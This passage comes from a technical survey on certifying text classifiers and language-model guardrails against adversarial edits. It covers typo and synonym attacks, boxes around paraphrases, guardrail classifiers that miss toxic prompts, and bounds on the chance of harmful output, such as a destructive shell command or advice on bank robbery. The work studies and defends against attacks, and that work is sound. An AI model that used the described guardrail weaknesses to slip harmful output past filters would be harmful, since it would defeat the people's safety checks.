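| AG News, typos | On attacked examples | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| AG News, typos | With interval bounds | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The second row shows most clearly why proofs are useful. After training on attacked examples, the classifier withstood that attack on about three quarters of the sentences, but an exhaustive search found a successful typo for most of them. The methods' results are much closer for synonyms. Three synonym substitutions also produce at most 5,136 cases per sentence, compared with more than 1.4 million for three typos, so it was feasible to check them all. The interval proof mainly saved time there, since it takes two passes through the network however many substitutions are possible.

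The intervals were very loose for networks without the special training. Huang and colleagues suspected that the simplex was too large, because the vectors of two synonyms can lie far apart. They switched to word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart, and the number of sentences they could certify rose by up to 33.2%.

These results are now dated, because the classifiers were shallow convolutional networks and later verifiers handle transformers with tighter bounds. In a survey, Casadio and colleagues list interval-based certificates for networks of around 100,000 parameters, and certificates based on random noise for models of around a billion. The noise-based certificates hold only with high probability.

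Later papers also define the allowed changes differently, which affects how useful their proofs are. *S-GBT* (2026) builds a word's synonym list from its k nearest neighbours in embedding space, within a fixed distance. This list can contain antonyms if the word vectors place them close together. The adjusted vectors were designed to prevent this. *CluCERT* (2025) defines a certified radius as the number of tokens that can change without changing the label. Taken literally, this definition allows any replacement, so a radius of 1 around "good film" would mean the classifier gives "bad film" the same label.

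### Boxes around paraphrases

Casadio and colleagues embed whole sentences to cover rephrasings that substitutions can't produce, such as "Are you a Robot?" becoming "Am I speaking with a person?". A pretrained encoder with 22 million parameters turns each sentence into a single vector, and a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units classifies a 30-number version of it. They built one classifier to recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, using the R-U-A-Robot dataset, and another to recognise medical queries.

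The region around a sentence comes from variations of it:

1. Generate variations automatically, by misspelling, deleting, repeating or reordering words, or by asking a language model to rewrite the sentence.
2. Embed the sentence and its variations.
3. Rotate the coordinates so that the axes follow the directions in which the points vary most, and take the smallest box around them.
4. Train the network on the worst points that a gradient search finds inside the boxes.
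5. Ask a verifier whether the network gives the right label throughout each box.

The convex hull of the points would fit more closely, but the time to construct it grows as the number of points to the power of 15, half the dimension of the space. Rotating the box makes it tighter and takes little computation. Casadio and colleagues call these boxes semantic subspaces, and their tool ANTONIO generates them. For the proofs they mainly used Marabou, a complete verifier for ReLU networks.

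They judge the result by three measures. Verifiability is the share of boxes on which the proof succeeds. Generalisability is the share of newly generated variations whose embeddings fall inside at least one box. Embedding error is the share of boxes that contain the embedding of at least one sentence from another class.

There is a trade-off between verifiability and generalisability. The table compares three kinds of region: boxes around variations, cubes of fixed half-width around each sentence, and one large box around the whole class, trimmed to exclude known sentences of the other class. The trained networks learned from the same kind of region that the verifier then checked. ERAN, an incomplete verifier, produced the values for the smallest cubes and the large box, and Marabou produced the rest.

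| Dataset | Region | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, trained on regions | New variations inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cubes, half-width 0.005 | 88.7% | 98.2% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Cubes, half-width 0.05 | 1.8% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| Robot questions | Boxes around word edits | 11.7% | 45.1% | 47.7% |
| Robot questions | One large box | 0% | 0% | 50.9% |
| Medical queries | Cubes, half-width 0.005 | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.09% |
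| Medical queries | Cubes, half-width 0.05 | 38.0% | 62.6% | 28.5% |
| Medical queries | Boxes around rewrites | 61.6% | 82.2% | 28.7% |
| Medical queries | One large box | 0% | 0% | 37.1% |

The tiny cubes have the best verification scores but are nearly useless. For medical queries, they contain only 10 of 11,209 new variations.

Boxes around actual variations do better on both measures. The word-edit boxes have about the same average volume as the larger cubes, but the verifier proved more than six times as many of them for the ordinary network, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Shape matters because the boxes extend in the directions real variations move. Together, the word-edit boxes fill only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of the box around the whole dataset but contain nearly half of the new variations.

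Adding the variations to the training data as extra examples did not have the same effect as training on the worst points. For the medical rewrites, it reduced the proved share from 61.6% to 38.2%. The proved share also depended on the verifier. On the best medical network, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, proved 88.4% of the boxes, while Marabou proved 82.2% and ERAN 57.4%. Two complete verifiers should agree if both run to completion, so at least some of Marabou's failures probably reflect limits on computation rather than errors by the classifier.

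Generalisability counts variations inside any box, including boxes where the proof failed, so the two measures do not combine into one guarantee. For robot questions, 47.7% of new variations fall inside the word-edit boxes, but the verifier proved only 45.1% of those boxes. If the proved boxes were typical, about a fifth of new variations would have a certificate. The share would be higher if boxes overlap and lower if the proved boxes tend to be the smaller ones.

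### When the box contains the wrong sentences

If an embedding error puts an unrelated question inside a box labelled "asks about being a robot", a proof that the classifier gives that label throughout the box also proves that it gets the question wrong. A proof over a latent line has the same problem when the line crosses a negation.

Casadio and colleagues trace this to two causes. The encoder may place sentences with different meanings close together, or the program that writes the variations may change the meaning. In their examples of the second cause, Vicuna, an open language model, rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. It also turned "Where did my period go??" into a request for help finding a misplaced object.

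Two annotators compared 290 variations with their originals to see how often the original label no longer applied. For Vicuna's rewrites of robot questions, one annotator judged the label wrong for 20% and the other for 24%. For its rewrites of medical queries, the figures were 4% and 0%, although the second annotator was unsure about 26%. Simple edits such as typos rarely made the label wrong. The annotators often disagreed on which sentences had kept their label, so these percentages are rough.

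A partial remedy is to discard any variation whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way. This filter removed a third of Vicuna's rewrites of robot questions. But it measures similarity with the same encoder that defines the box, so it keeps both sentences if the encoder wrongly places them together.

Training on imprecise boxes can also damage the classifier. In experiments that mixed typos, word edits and Vicuna's rewrites, the robot-question classifier caught 98.6% of the relevant test questions after training on the boxes, up from 91.3%, but only 85.0% of its positive answers were right, down from 95.7%. With a larger encoder of 2.7 billion parameters, it caught 99.8%, but about two in five of its positive answers were wrong. One would expect this pattern if the boxes contain unrelated questions and training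 forces the network to accept them. Casadio and colleagues consider false alarms tolerable for a filter that must never miss a question about its identity.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) states the aim more precisely. For a sentence x, one writes down a finite family of edits that keep the meaning and another finite family that change it, for example by adding a negation or replacing a name. Let

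- R_inv be the largest distance from E(x) to the embedding of a meaning-preserving edit, and
- R_sig be the smallest distance from E(x) to the embedding of a meaning-changing edit.

If R_inv is smaller than R_sig, a ball with a radius between the two contains all the first family and none of the second. If R_inv is larger, no ball centred on E(x) can separate them. A small R_inv is not enough on its own, since an encoder that gave every text the same vector would have R_inv = 0 and R_sig = 0. Once the families are fixed, the comparison is arithmetic. According to the paper, it is not a semantic property of the encoder, and it implies nothing about edits outside those families.

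### Guardrails on large language models

The encoders above are small, and the verified part is tiny. Kezins and colleagues apply the same idea to guardrail classifiers, which screen the messages that go into or come out of a language model. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and placed their regions at the last hidden state, just before the final layer. The final layer computes

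f(x) = σ(w·x + b),

where σ is the sigmoid function, and the classifier flags a prompt as harmful if f(x) exceeds a threshold τ.

The lowest score over a box with lower limits lᵢ and upper limits uᵢ can be computed directly. The sigmoid always increases, so f is lowest where w·x + b is lowest. The interval rule for affine layers gives this point by setting xᵢ to lᵢ where wᵢ is positive and to uᵢ where wᵢ is negative. For example, suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b = 0.5, and the coordinates range from 1 to 2 and from 0 to 3. The lowest score is at (1, 3), where the sum is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the score is about 0.38, so this point fails a threshold of 0.48. If the box is rotated, rotating the weights in the same way keeps the answer exact.

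This test is sound and complete for the final layer, because every point in the box passes if the worst one does, and otherwise the worst point is a counterexample.

Kezins and colleagues defined the region of harm using the hidden states of 10,000 toxic prompts from the ToxiGen dataset. They tried one rotated box around all the hidden states, and also several boxes around clusters of them. Every configuration of every model contained a failing point. They report only one verdict per configuration, so we can't tell how many of the cluster boxes failed.

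They interpret the failures as safety holes, and the raw prompts support this. The lowest scores among the 10,000 toxic prompts were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below the thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80, so each guardrail misses at least one real toxic prompt. A single box around all the prompts therefore had to fail, whatever its shape. Running each classifier on the 10,000 prompts would have given the same result and also shown which prompts it missed.

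A box would probably fail even if every prompt passed. Its worst corner combines the worst value of each coordinate, and these values may come from thousands of different prompts. Llama's hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. If each contributed equally and independently to the sum and followed a normal distribution, the lowest of 10,000 values would lie nearly four standard deviations below the mean in each coordinate. The sum at the corner would then be almost 250 of the sum's own standard deviations below the average prompt's. Real coordinates don't contribute equally or independently, but the corner is still likely to be far from anything a prompt produces.

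Some of the boxes also contained harmless prompts. In a trial with 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts that were not used to draw the box, the GPT-2 box contained 83% of the toxic prompts, but its precision was only 56% because it also contained many of the harmless ones. A good guardrail should score harmless prompts below the threshold, so it should fail the test on such a box.

The Llama box had the opposite problem. Its precision was 89%, but it captured only 23% of the new toxic prompts. Kezins and colleagues attribute this to how widely the larger model spreads its representations of harm, and also name high dimension as a limit of the method. Dimension alone would explain much of the low capture rate. When 9,900 prompts define the box, a new prompt from the same source has a 2 in 9,901 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum in any one coordinate. With 4,096 independent coordinates,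 it stays inside all the ranges about 44% of the time. With 768, as in the smallest GPT-2, the figure is about 86%, close to the measured 83%. Rotating the axes to fit the 9,900 prompts would make the Llama box fit those prompts more tightly, which could account for part of the remaining gap between 44% and 23%.

### Replacing the box with a probability distribution

A box weights its empty corners as heavily as its crowded middle, so Kezins and colleagues also fitted Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of bell-shaped distributions, to the hidden states. An affine function of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian, so the sum w·x + b has a known mean and standard deviation under each component. The threshold can be converted to the same scale, where 0.8 becomes ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the sum had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 under one component, about 79% of that component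 would lie above the threshold. The coverage is the weighted average of these percentages over all components.

They computed it at two thresholds. The optimal threshold best balances missed prompts against false alarms, and the pessimistic one is the lowest score of any toxic prompt in a test set of 100.

| Model | Coverage, optimal threshold | Coverage, pessimistic threshold | Toxic test prompts flagged, optimal threshold |
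|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 86% |

Coverage here means the probability that a hidden state drawn from the fitted mixture scores above the threshold. It is exact for the mixture, but real prompts may follow a different distribution. The last column gives ordinary test results, which can differ considerably from the modelled coverage. BERT flagged 86 of 100 toxic prompts, while its modelled coverage was 55%. For GPT-2, the modelled coverage is higher than the test result. The test results are only an approximate standard, because the test set is small and the thresholds were chosen on it. For Llama, there were too few prompts to estimate how all the coordinates vary together, so its mixture ignores correlations within each component. This can make the estimated spread of the scores, and therefore the coverage, too high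 or too low.

### What a proof and a failing point say about text

Proofs and counterexamples transfer to text differently. If the verifier proves the property for R, then every sentence s with E(s) in R gets the label y, including sentences nobody has written. To check whether the proof covers a given sentence, we run the encoder once and compare the embedding with the sides of the box. If the embedding falls outside, the proof does not establish that sentence's label.

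The check has little use once a sentence has arrived, because running the classifier gives the label directly. The proof is useful beforehand, for sentences that users have not yet sent, so its value depends heavily on how many of those sentences the region will contain.

Suppose the verifier finds a vector v in R with the wrong label. This shows that the classifier makes a mistake on text only if some sentence has the embedding v, or one close enough to get the same wrong label. Sentences are discrete and the encoder has no inverse, so most vectors in a box are not the embedding of any sentence. Kezins and colleagues could not turn their failing points back into prompts. A verifier that is complete for vectors is therefore incomplete for text. It can prove that every sentence in the region gets the right label, but a counterexample does not settle whether any sentence gets the wrong one.

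With substitution lists, one can often resolve a failure by testing the sentences themselves, as Huang and colleagues did in their exhaustive checks. With a latent region and a decoder, every failing code produces an output that someone can read. With a box around paraphrases, one can test the sentences that defined the box and perhaps generate more, but even if the classifier gets them all right, it could still misclassify a sentence elsewhere in the box.

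### Whether held-out paraphrases measure coverage

One could reply that generalisability already measures how much text the region covers. Nobody can list every way to ask a question, but one can generate thousands of new phrasings and count how many fall inside the region. If 90% fell inside verified boxes, a user's question would seem likely to fall inside one too.

This works as an estimate for the process that produced the new versions, but Casadio and colleagues produced them by editing the same sentences that the boxes surround, with much the same editing programs. Some may be repeats, since a short question has few words to delete or verbs to negate. A user who asks in words unrelated to any sentence in the dataset is a harder test, and the percentage doesn't directly measure how well the boxes cover such questions. The ToxiGen trial is closer to the test one would want, because its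 200 prompts were new, and the Llama box missed 77% of the toxic ones.

Even a perfect estimate would remain a percentage. To certify a classifier on *everything* a paraphraser G can produce from a latent region S, one needs two statements:

E(G(z)) is in R for every z in S, and

N(v) = y for every v in R.

Together, the two statements imply the original property, N(E(G(z))) = y. Embedding-space verifiers prove the second statement. The first is about the decoder and encoder, and sampling cannot prove it.

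A region R is useful when a compact description stands for too many sentences to list. If the paraphraser has a short, finite list of outputs, one can run the classifier on each output instead of embedding them all and drawing R around them. Word-substitution lists compactly describe a large set of sentences, and with a fixed table of word vectors the simplex provably contains every combination. With a sentence encoder, the verifier would have to compute R by carrying bounds from the word lists through the whole encoder, rather than draw it around examples. Transformer verifiers can do this in principle, with the limits on depth and the loose bounds described earlier.

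A free-form paraphraser also needs a limit on its output, since sampling from the full softmax can produce any string. Discarding every paraphrase whose embedding falls outside R would make the first statement true by construction, but the certificate would then cover only the paraphrases that pass the filter.

A box built from more paraphrases is more likely to contain the next one. Suppose the rotation is fixed in advance and the box is the smallest one around the embeddings of n independent paraphrases of one sentence. In 30 dimensions, the chance that the next paraphrase falls outside is at most 60/(n + 1). Getting this bound below 1% takes about 6,000 paraphrases of a single sentence, whereas the word-edit boxes used six variations each.

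## Bounding the probability of a misclassified sentence

A decoder that samples its tokens can produce any string, so almost every classifier will misclassify some of its possible output. Those sentences may still be improbable. If their combined probability is 0.001, it may not matter that there are trillions of them. A verifier can bound this probability without changing the decoder, either by adding up the exact probabilities of the most likely sentences or by sampling sentences from the decoder and counting the mistakes.

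### Adding up the likeliest sentences

BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, takes a language model, a fixed prompt and a test that accepts or rejects a finished response. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the response passes. It keeps the responses explored so far in a tree, the token trie, where each branch adds one token. A node's probability is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. The nodes at the ends of the branches form the frontier. Some of these are finished responses that passed or failed the test, and the rest are still open. The procedure is as follows:

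1. Start with the empty response, which is open and has probability 1. The bounds are 0 and 1.
2. Pick the open node with the highest probability.
3. If it is a finished response, run the test. If it passes, add its probability to the lower bound. If it fails, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
4. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add a node for each.
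5. Stop when no open node has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when the budget runs out. Otherwise return to step 2.

In BEAVER's worked example, a model is asked to list all the files in a folder and answers with a shell command. The test rejects any command that contains "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" (which changes permissions) or the path of the password file. The first run of the model gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15 and "rm" 0.12, while three other options share 0.13. BEAVER extends "ls" first and finds two finished commands, "ls -la" with probability 0.30 and plain "ls" with 0.18. Both pass, so the lower bound rises to 0.48. Later "echo ~" passes with 0.10, and "rm -rf /home" fails with 0.09. At a tolerance of 0.08, the search ends there, after eight runs of the model, with a lower bound of 0.58 and an upper bound of 0.91. The remaining 0.33 belongs to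 eight open nodes, each with a probability of at most 0.06.

The bounds hold after every step. Extending a node divides its probability among its children, so the probabilities on the frontier always add up to 1. Every possible response is either on the frontier or continues exactly one unfinished node there. The true probability of passing is therefore at least the total probability of the nodes that passed, and at most that total plus the probability of the unfinished nodes.

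Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no method that extends one node per run can reach the tolerance in fewer runs. The partial responses of any given length have a combined probability of at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can have a probability above ε. With ε = 0.001 and a limit of 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs, however large the vocabulary is. The gap between the bounds can still be wide, because the probabilities of many open nodes below ε can add up.

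### Toxic continuations of up to 32 tokens

One experiment with BEAVER uses Detoxify, a classifier of toxic language, as the test. The experiment combined 50 sentence openings known to provoke toxic continuations with system prompts that urge the model to be offensive, and drew 300 of the combinations at random. Responses could be up to 32 tokens long. A response counts as toxic if Detoxify gives it or any of its prefixes a score of at least 0.5. BEAVER certifies a prompt as risky if it proves that the model's response is toxic with a probability above 10%, and as safe if it proves that the probability is at most 10%. It leaves all other prompts undecided.

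| Model | Risky | Safe | Open | Open with the sampling baseline | Average bounds on the non-toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 158 | 0.684 to 0.908 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 232 | 0.566 to 0.786 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 248 | 0.031 to 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 268 | 0.004 to 0.394 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 266 | 0.022 to 0.237 |

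Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER certifies up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampling baseline. The 7.6 appears to be the ratio of the totals over all five models, because the ratio for individual models ranges from about 5 for Gemma to 23 for Qwen3-30B. BEAVER also ran the models less than a quarter as often as the baseline and took about two minutes per prompt.

The baseline is weak, however. It draws responses at random, but it adds or subtracts only the exact probability of each new response. A particular 32-token response usually has a tiny probability, so even dozens of toxic ones hardly move the bound. Counting the toxic responses would work much better. The budget of 2,500 tokens allows 78 full-length responses, and 18 toxic ones among them would show, at 99.9% confidence, that the toxic share is above 10%. For Gemma the toxic share averages at least 68%, so most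 of its risky prompts would be easy to detect this way. The factor of 7.6 therefore compares BEAVER with another method that gives certainty, and is little help in judging BEAVER against ordinary sampling.

The definition of toxicity also helps BEAVER. Once a prefix is toxic, every continuation counts as toxic, so BEAVER can classify them all at once. Most text classifiers lack this property. "The film was dreadful" is negative, but "The film was dreadful until the superb second half" may not be. For a sentiment classifier, BEAVER would have to finish each sentence before testing it, when the probability is spread over many more nodes.

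This spreading can be serious in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues collected 301 cases in which Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking decided in its reasoning to refuse a toxic request, and BEAVER could certify the answer as safe in only one of them. They explain that a refusal can continue in many phrasings, each with a probability below the tolerance. A decoder that paraphrases well would cause the same problem because it is meant to produce many phrasings.

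Reducing the tolerance ε tightens the bounds only slowly. For toxicity on Qwen3-4B, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of runs from 82 to 4,068 but narrowed the average gap between the bounds only from 0.27 to 0.18.

### Fixed cut-offs and one-sided searches

At each step, LLMChecker, the tool by Gross and colleagues, selects the most likely tokens to follow, stopping when their combined probability reaches a threshold α or when it has k of them. It assigns all remaining probability to a terminal state where generation stops. A standard model checker then calculates the probability that the text ever has a given property, such as leaning towards male terms.

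The answer is exact for this shortened process but only a lower bound for the real model, because the missing texts may have the property too. With α = 0.8 and five tokens, the followed texts may hold as little as 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the probability, and even less if k tokens don't reach the threshold. Gross and colleagues report a probability of 0.0365 that Mistral-7B's continuation of "The player won because" leans towards male terms. Judging by these settings alone, the true value could be 0.7. BEAVER avoids this problem by adding the probability of the unlikely tokens it drops to its upper bound.

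A cut-off at each step is also inefficient because it keeps a likely token even after a very unlikely prefix, whereas BEAVER ranks whole prefixes. The Mistral calculation produced 255,085 states and took more than 13 hours for five tokens. The texts in these experiments were 2 to 10 tokens long.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that looks only for harmful responses. It searches a tree like BEAVER's, but prioritizes nodes that are probable and whose activations in the model are similar to those of example harmful responses. This similarity heuristic may be misleading, but the bound remains sound because the algorithm adds up only the exact probabilities of responses that have failed the test.

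The search can find harmful responses that random sampling would almost never produce. Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B about ways to rob a bank. At a temperature of 0.4, a search with a budget of 1,000 tokens proved that the probability of a harmful response is at least 1.34 × 10⁻⁶. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful response and gave an upper limit of 10% at 95% confidence, about 75,000 times the lower bound. The lower bound proves that the model can give a harmful response, but no lower bound can prove that harmful responses are rare.

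Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of this method and gave it the same budget per prompt as BEAVER. Of 50 toxicity prompts, it certified 20 as risky for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER certified 47. For Qwen3-4B, it certified 6 and BEAVER certified 8. The original code might perform differently.

### From one prompt to a region of latent codes

All three methods keep the prompt fixed. They would also work for a decoder that starts from a single latent code z, with z in place of the prompt. A certificate for a region S, however, needs bounds that hold for every code in S. The derivation below extends BEAVER to this case, an extension that Wadhwa and colleagues neither propose nor test.

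Take one complete sentence x₁, …, xₙ that ends with the end token. As in the margin certificate, feed the decoder the fixed prefix x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ at step t, so that only z varies. But the token no longer needs the highest logit throughout S. It needs only a probability, which softmax gives as

pₜ(z) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(ℓₜ[u] − ℓₜ[xₜ])), summed over all tokens u other than xₜ.

Suppose a verifier proves that each difference ℓₜ[u] − ℓₜ[xₜ] is at most Dₜ[u] for every z in S. Then the probability of xₜ is always at least

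qₜ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(Dₜ[u])).

Every code in S therefore produces the whole sentence with a probability of at least q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ. Two different complete sentences can't both be the output, so we can add their probabilities:

Pr[C(G(z)) = y] ≥ Σ q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ, summed over any list of sentences that C labels y.

To make the list, the verifier runs the classifier C on each sentence in the usual way. It doesn't propagate bounds through C, so C can be a network of any size or type. There is no argmax either, so the bounds tighten as S gets smaller.

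The interval proof failed for the greedy toy decoder, but if the decoder samples instead, we can bound the probability of a correct label. The logits of "good", "fine" and "bad" are 1 + z, 1 − z and −3, with z between −0.1 and 0.1, and the classifier is wrong only about "bad". "Good" and "fine" each have a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^0.2 + e^−3.9) = 0.446, so the label is correct with a probability of at least 0.892. The true probability is about 0.991 for every z in the range. Splitting the range at zero raises the bound to 0.942 on each half, which halves the gap to the true value.

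The lower bound on a sentence's probability gets looser as the sentence gets longer, because it is the product of the bounds on its tokens. If each bound qₜ is 95% of the token's true probability, the bound for a 20-token sentence is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the sentence's true probability. With sentences of this length, the guarantee would be at most 0.36, even if the list contained every possible sentence and the classifier were right about all of them. A guarantee of 0.99 would require each qₜ to be about 99.95% of the token's true probability.

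Much of this loss is avoidable. In the toy example, "good" is least likely at z = −0.1 and "fine" at z = 0.1, but the sum combines both minimums as if they occurred at the same z. Any probability "good" loses must go to other words, and the label is still right if it goes to "fine". Only "bad" makes the label wrong, and its probability is at most 1/(1 + 2e^3.9), or about 0.010. This gives a guarantee of 0.990, almost the true value.

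A verifier can apply this reasoning to the whole tree, starting at the ends of the sentences. Each correctly classified sentence gets a guarantee of 1, and each misclassified sentence or open node gets 0. For a node with children, the verifier first gives every child its lowest possible probability. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the child that has the lowest guarantee and filling each child to its upper limit before moving to the next, until none remains. The node's guarantee is the average of its children's guarantees, weighted by these probabilities. This is sound because the true probabilities at any z satisfy the same limits, and no allocation within those limits gives a lower average.

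Bounding the followed tokens together can give a much tighter result than multiplying separate lower bounds. Suppose that at the centre of the region the followed tokens hold 99% of the probability at every step, and that each logit can move by up to 0.1 in either direction. Using separate bounds can multiply the guarantee by e^−0.2 at each step, which leaves less than 2% after 20 steps. But the odds of choosing a token outside the followed set rise by at most a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, at each step. If every followed sentence is right, the joint bound therefore shows that the probability of a right sentence is at least about 0.78 after 20 steps, compared with 0.82 at the centre.

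Following 99% of the probability at every step is harder. BEAVER left a wide gap on many toxicity prompts even with a single fixed input, and replacing that input with a region can only widen the gap. Each extension of a node would also require calculating bounds through the decoder instead of running it once. The transformer verifiers described earlier take between several seconds and many minutes per sentence. At that speed, the roughly 500 extensions that BEAVER needed for an average toxicity prompt could take from an hour or two to several days.

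The method also depends on sampling from the full softmax. Under greedy decoding, every sentence has a probability of 0 or 1, and top-k or top-p sampling makes probabilities drop abruptly to zero at the cut-offs.

### Drawing latent codes at random

Random sampling needs no bounds on the decoder. One chooses a probability distribution over the latent region, draws codes from it, decodes each one and runs the classifier on the text.

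Suppose that 1,000 draws produce no misclassified sentence. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 0.001 at p = 0.0069. We can therefore be 99.9% confident that the failure rate is below 0.69%. In general, n draws without a failure give an upper limit of 1 − α^(1/n) at confidence 1 − α. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this to samples that contain failures; five failures in 1,000 draws give a limit of about 1.6%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which divides α between a lower and an upper limit, so their formula gives 0.76% instead of 0.69% when there are no failures.

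This method works with greedy decoding, beam search or sampling, and with a decoder of any size. But the limit falls only in inverse proportion to the number of draws, so showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 6.9 million draws without a failure. One must also fix the number of draws in advance, because the stated confidence doesn't hold if one keeps drawing until the result looks good.

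The failure rate is an average over the chosen distribution. A classifier that fails on 0.1% of the codes has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 draws without a mistake, and an attacker can search for those codes. Sampling estimates the share of codes that fail, with a level of confidence. Mirman and colleagues calculated guaranteed bounds on such a share for an image decoder, but only along a line segment.

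If the decoder samples its tokens, the failure rate is an average over both codes and token choices. A failure rate of 0.5% could mean that every code fails once in 200 attempts, or that one code in 200 always fails. To distinguish these cases, one can draw codes at random and bound each code's failure probability with BEAVER. Each code is a single point, so this doesn't require the region-wide bounds derived above.

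Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 toxicity prompts at random from 5,000 combinations of a request and a system prompt. BEAVER proved 54 of them risky for Qwen3-4B, which shows with 95% confidence that at least 13.8% of all the combinations are risky. The same calculation for the 142 safe prompts would show that at least about 42% are safe. The statistical uncertainty comes only from the choice of prompts, because each verdict is a proof.

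Other recent work on text also bounds failure rates statistically, though without a latent region. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues) defines a distribution over multi-turn conversations and bounds the probability that a model gives a catastrophic response. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studies how many responses a model generates before an unsafe one appears. Because unsafe responses may be too rare to observe in any practical number of samples, it uses survival analysis, the branch of statistics for waiting times whose end is not always observed.

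### Voting over noisy codes

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for every code in a ball, but the guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts from any function f that assigns labels to vectors and defines a smoothed classifier g, where g(z) is the label f gives most often when we add Gaussian noise to z. For a text decoder, we can set f(z) = C(G(z)). The theorem assumes nothing about how f computes its labels, so f may contain argmaxes, feedback and any number of layers.

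Although f can jump, the share of noisy codes that receive a given label can't. This share is an average over a cloud of codes around z. If z moves slightly, the new cloud overlaps almost entirely with the old one, so the average changes only slightly. Suppose the label y has a share of at least p at z, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. At distance r from z, the share is then at least

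Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This stays above one half as long as r is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p), the radius given earlier for noisy images. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

A decoder with a single latent number shows that the certified radius can't be increased without knowing more about f. Suppose the decoder writes "yes" when z is positive and "no" when z is negative, and the classifier gives the two words different labels. At z = 0.64, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves the code positive 90% of the time. The certified radius is 0.64, which reaches exactly to z = 0, where the two labels are equally likely. The formula also gives a lower bound on the share of noisy codes that receive the label y at each point inside the ball. For instance, the share is at least 75% at every code within 0.3 of the centre.

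In practice we estimate p from samples, so it needs a confidence bound. If 900 of 1,000 noisy codes receive the label y, we can state with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least about 0.87, and the radius shrinks to about 0.56. If all 1,000 do, p is at least 0.9931 and the radius is 1.23. We compute both radii for the worst case, in which a single rival label receives all the other votes. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes this as a simpler but looser version of a bound that takes the runner-up's share into account. If p is 0.9 and no rival label has a probability above 0.02, the tighter bound raises the radius from 0.64 to 0.83.

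*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) states that the prediction of g, not of C, stays the same within the radius. To benefit from this guarantee, a system would have to deploy the vote. For each incoming text, it would find a latent code, add noise perhaps 1,000 times, decode every noisy code and classify the results. The guarantee would cover a user's paraphrase only if the encoder placed it inside the ball.

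The noise also moves a code much further than the certified radius. In 32 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 moves it by about 0.5 × √32, or 2.8, which is more than four times the radius of 0.64. For p to reach 0.9, the classifier must give the label y to 90% of the texts decoded at such distances. A short step in latent space can insert a "not", so the correct label for many of those texts may not be y. Less noise would keep the texts closer in meaning, but the radius shrinks in the same proportion unless p rises.

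The shape of the region is another limitation. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that standard Gaussian smoothing certifies only balls, which extend equally in all directions, and mentions work on other shapes. A ball can't extend further for a harmless change of wording than for a change that reverses the meaning.

Smoothing scales well. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images against pixel changes of length up to 0.5. No other certified defence had worked on that dataset at the time. Wong and Kolter later applied smoothing directly to the latent space of their image generator.

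Seferis and colleagues take a vote over a model's text answers to noisy images, so the function they smooth already includes a complete autoregressive decoder. *Label Forensics* is closer to latent smoothing because it adds noise to a sentence's embedding, but it only estimates the noise level at which, say, 70% of the labels stay the same. If the noise is equal in all directions, a proven lower bound of 70% on that share would guarantee the same majority label for every embedding within 0.52 standard deviations of the original. Proving the bound would require fresh samples, because the search used the first ones to choose the noise level.
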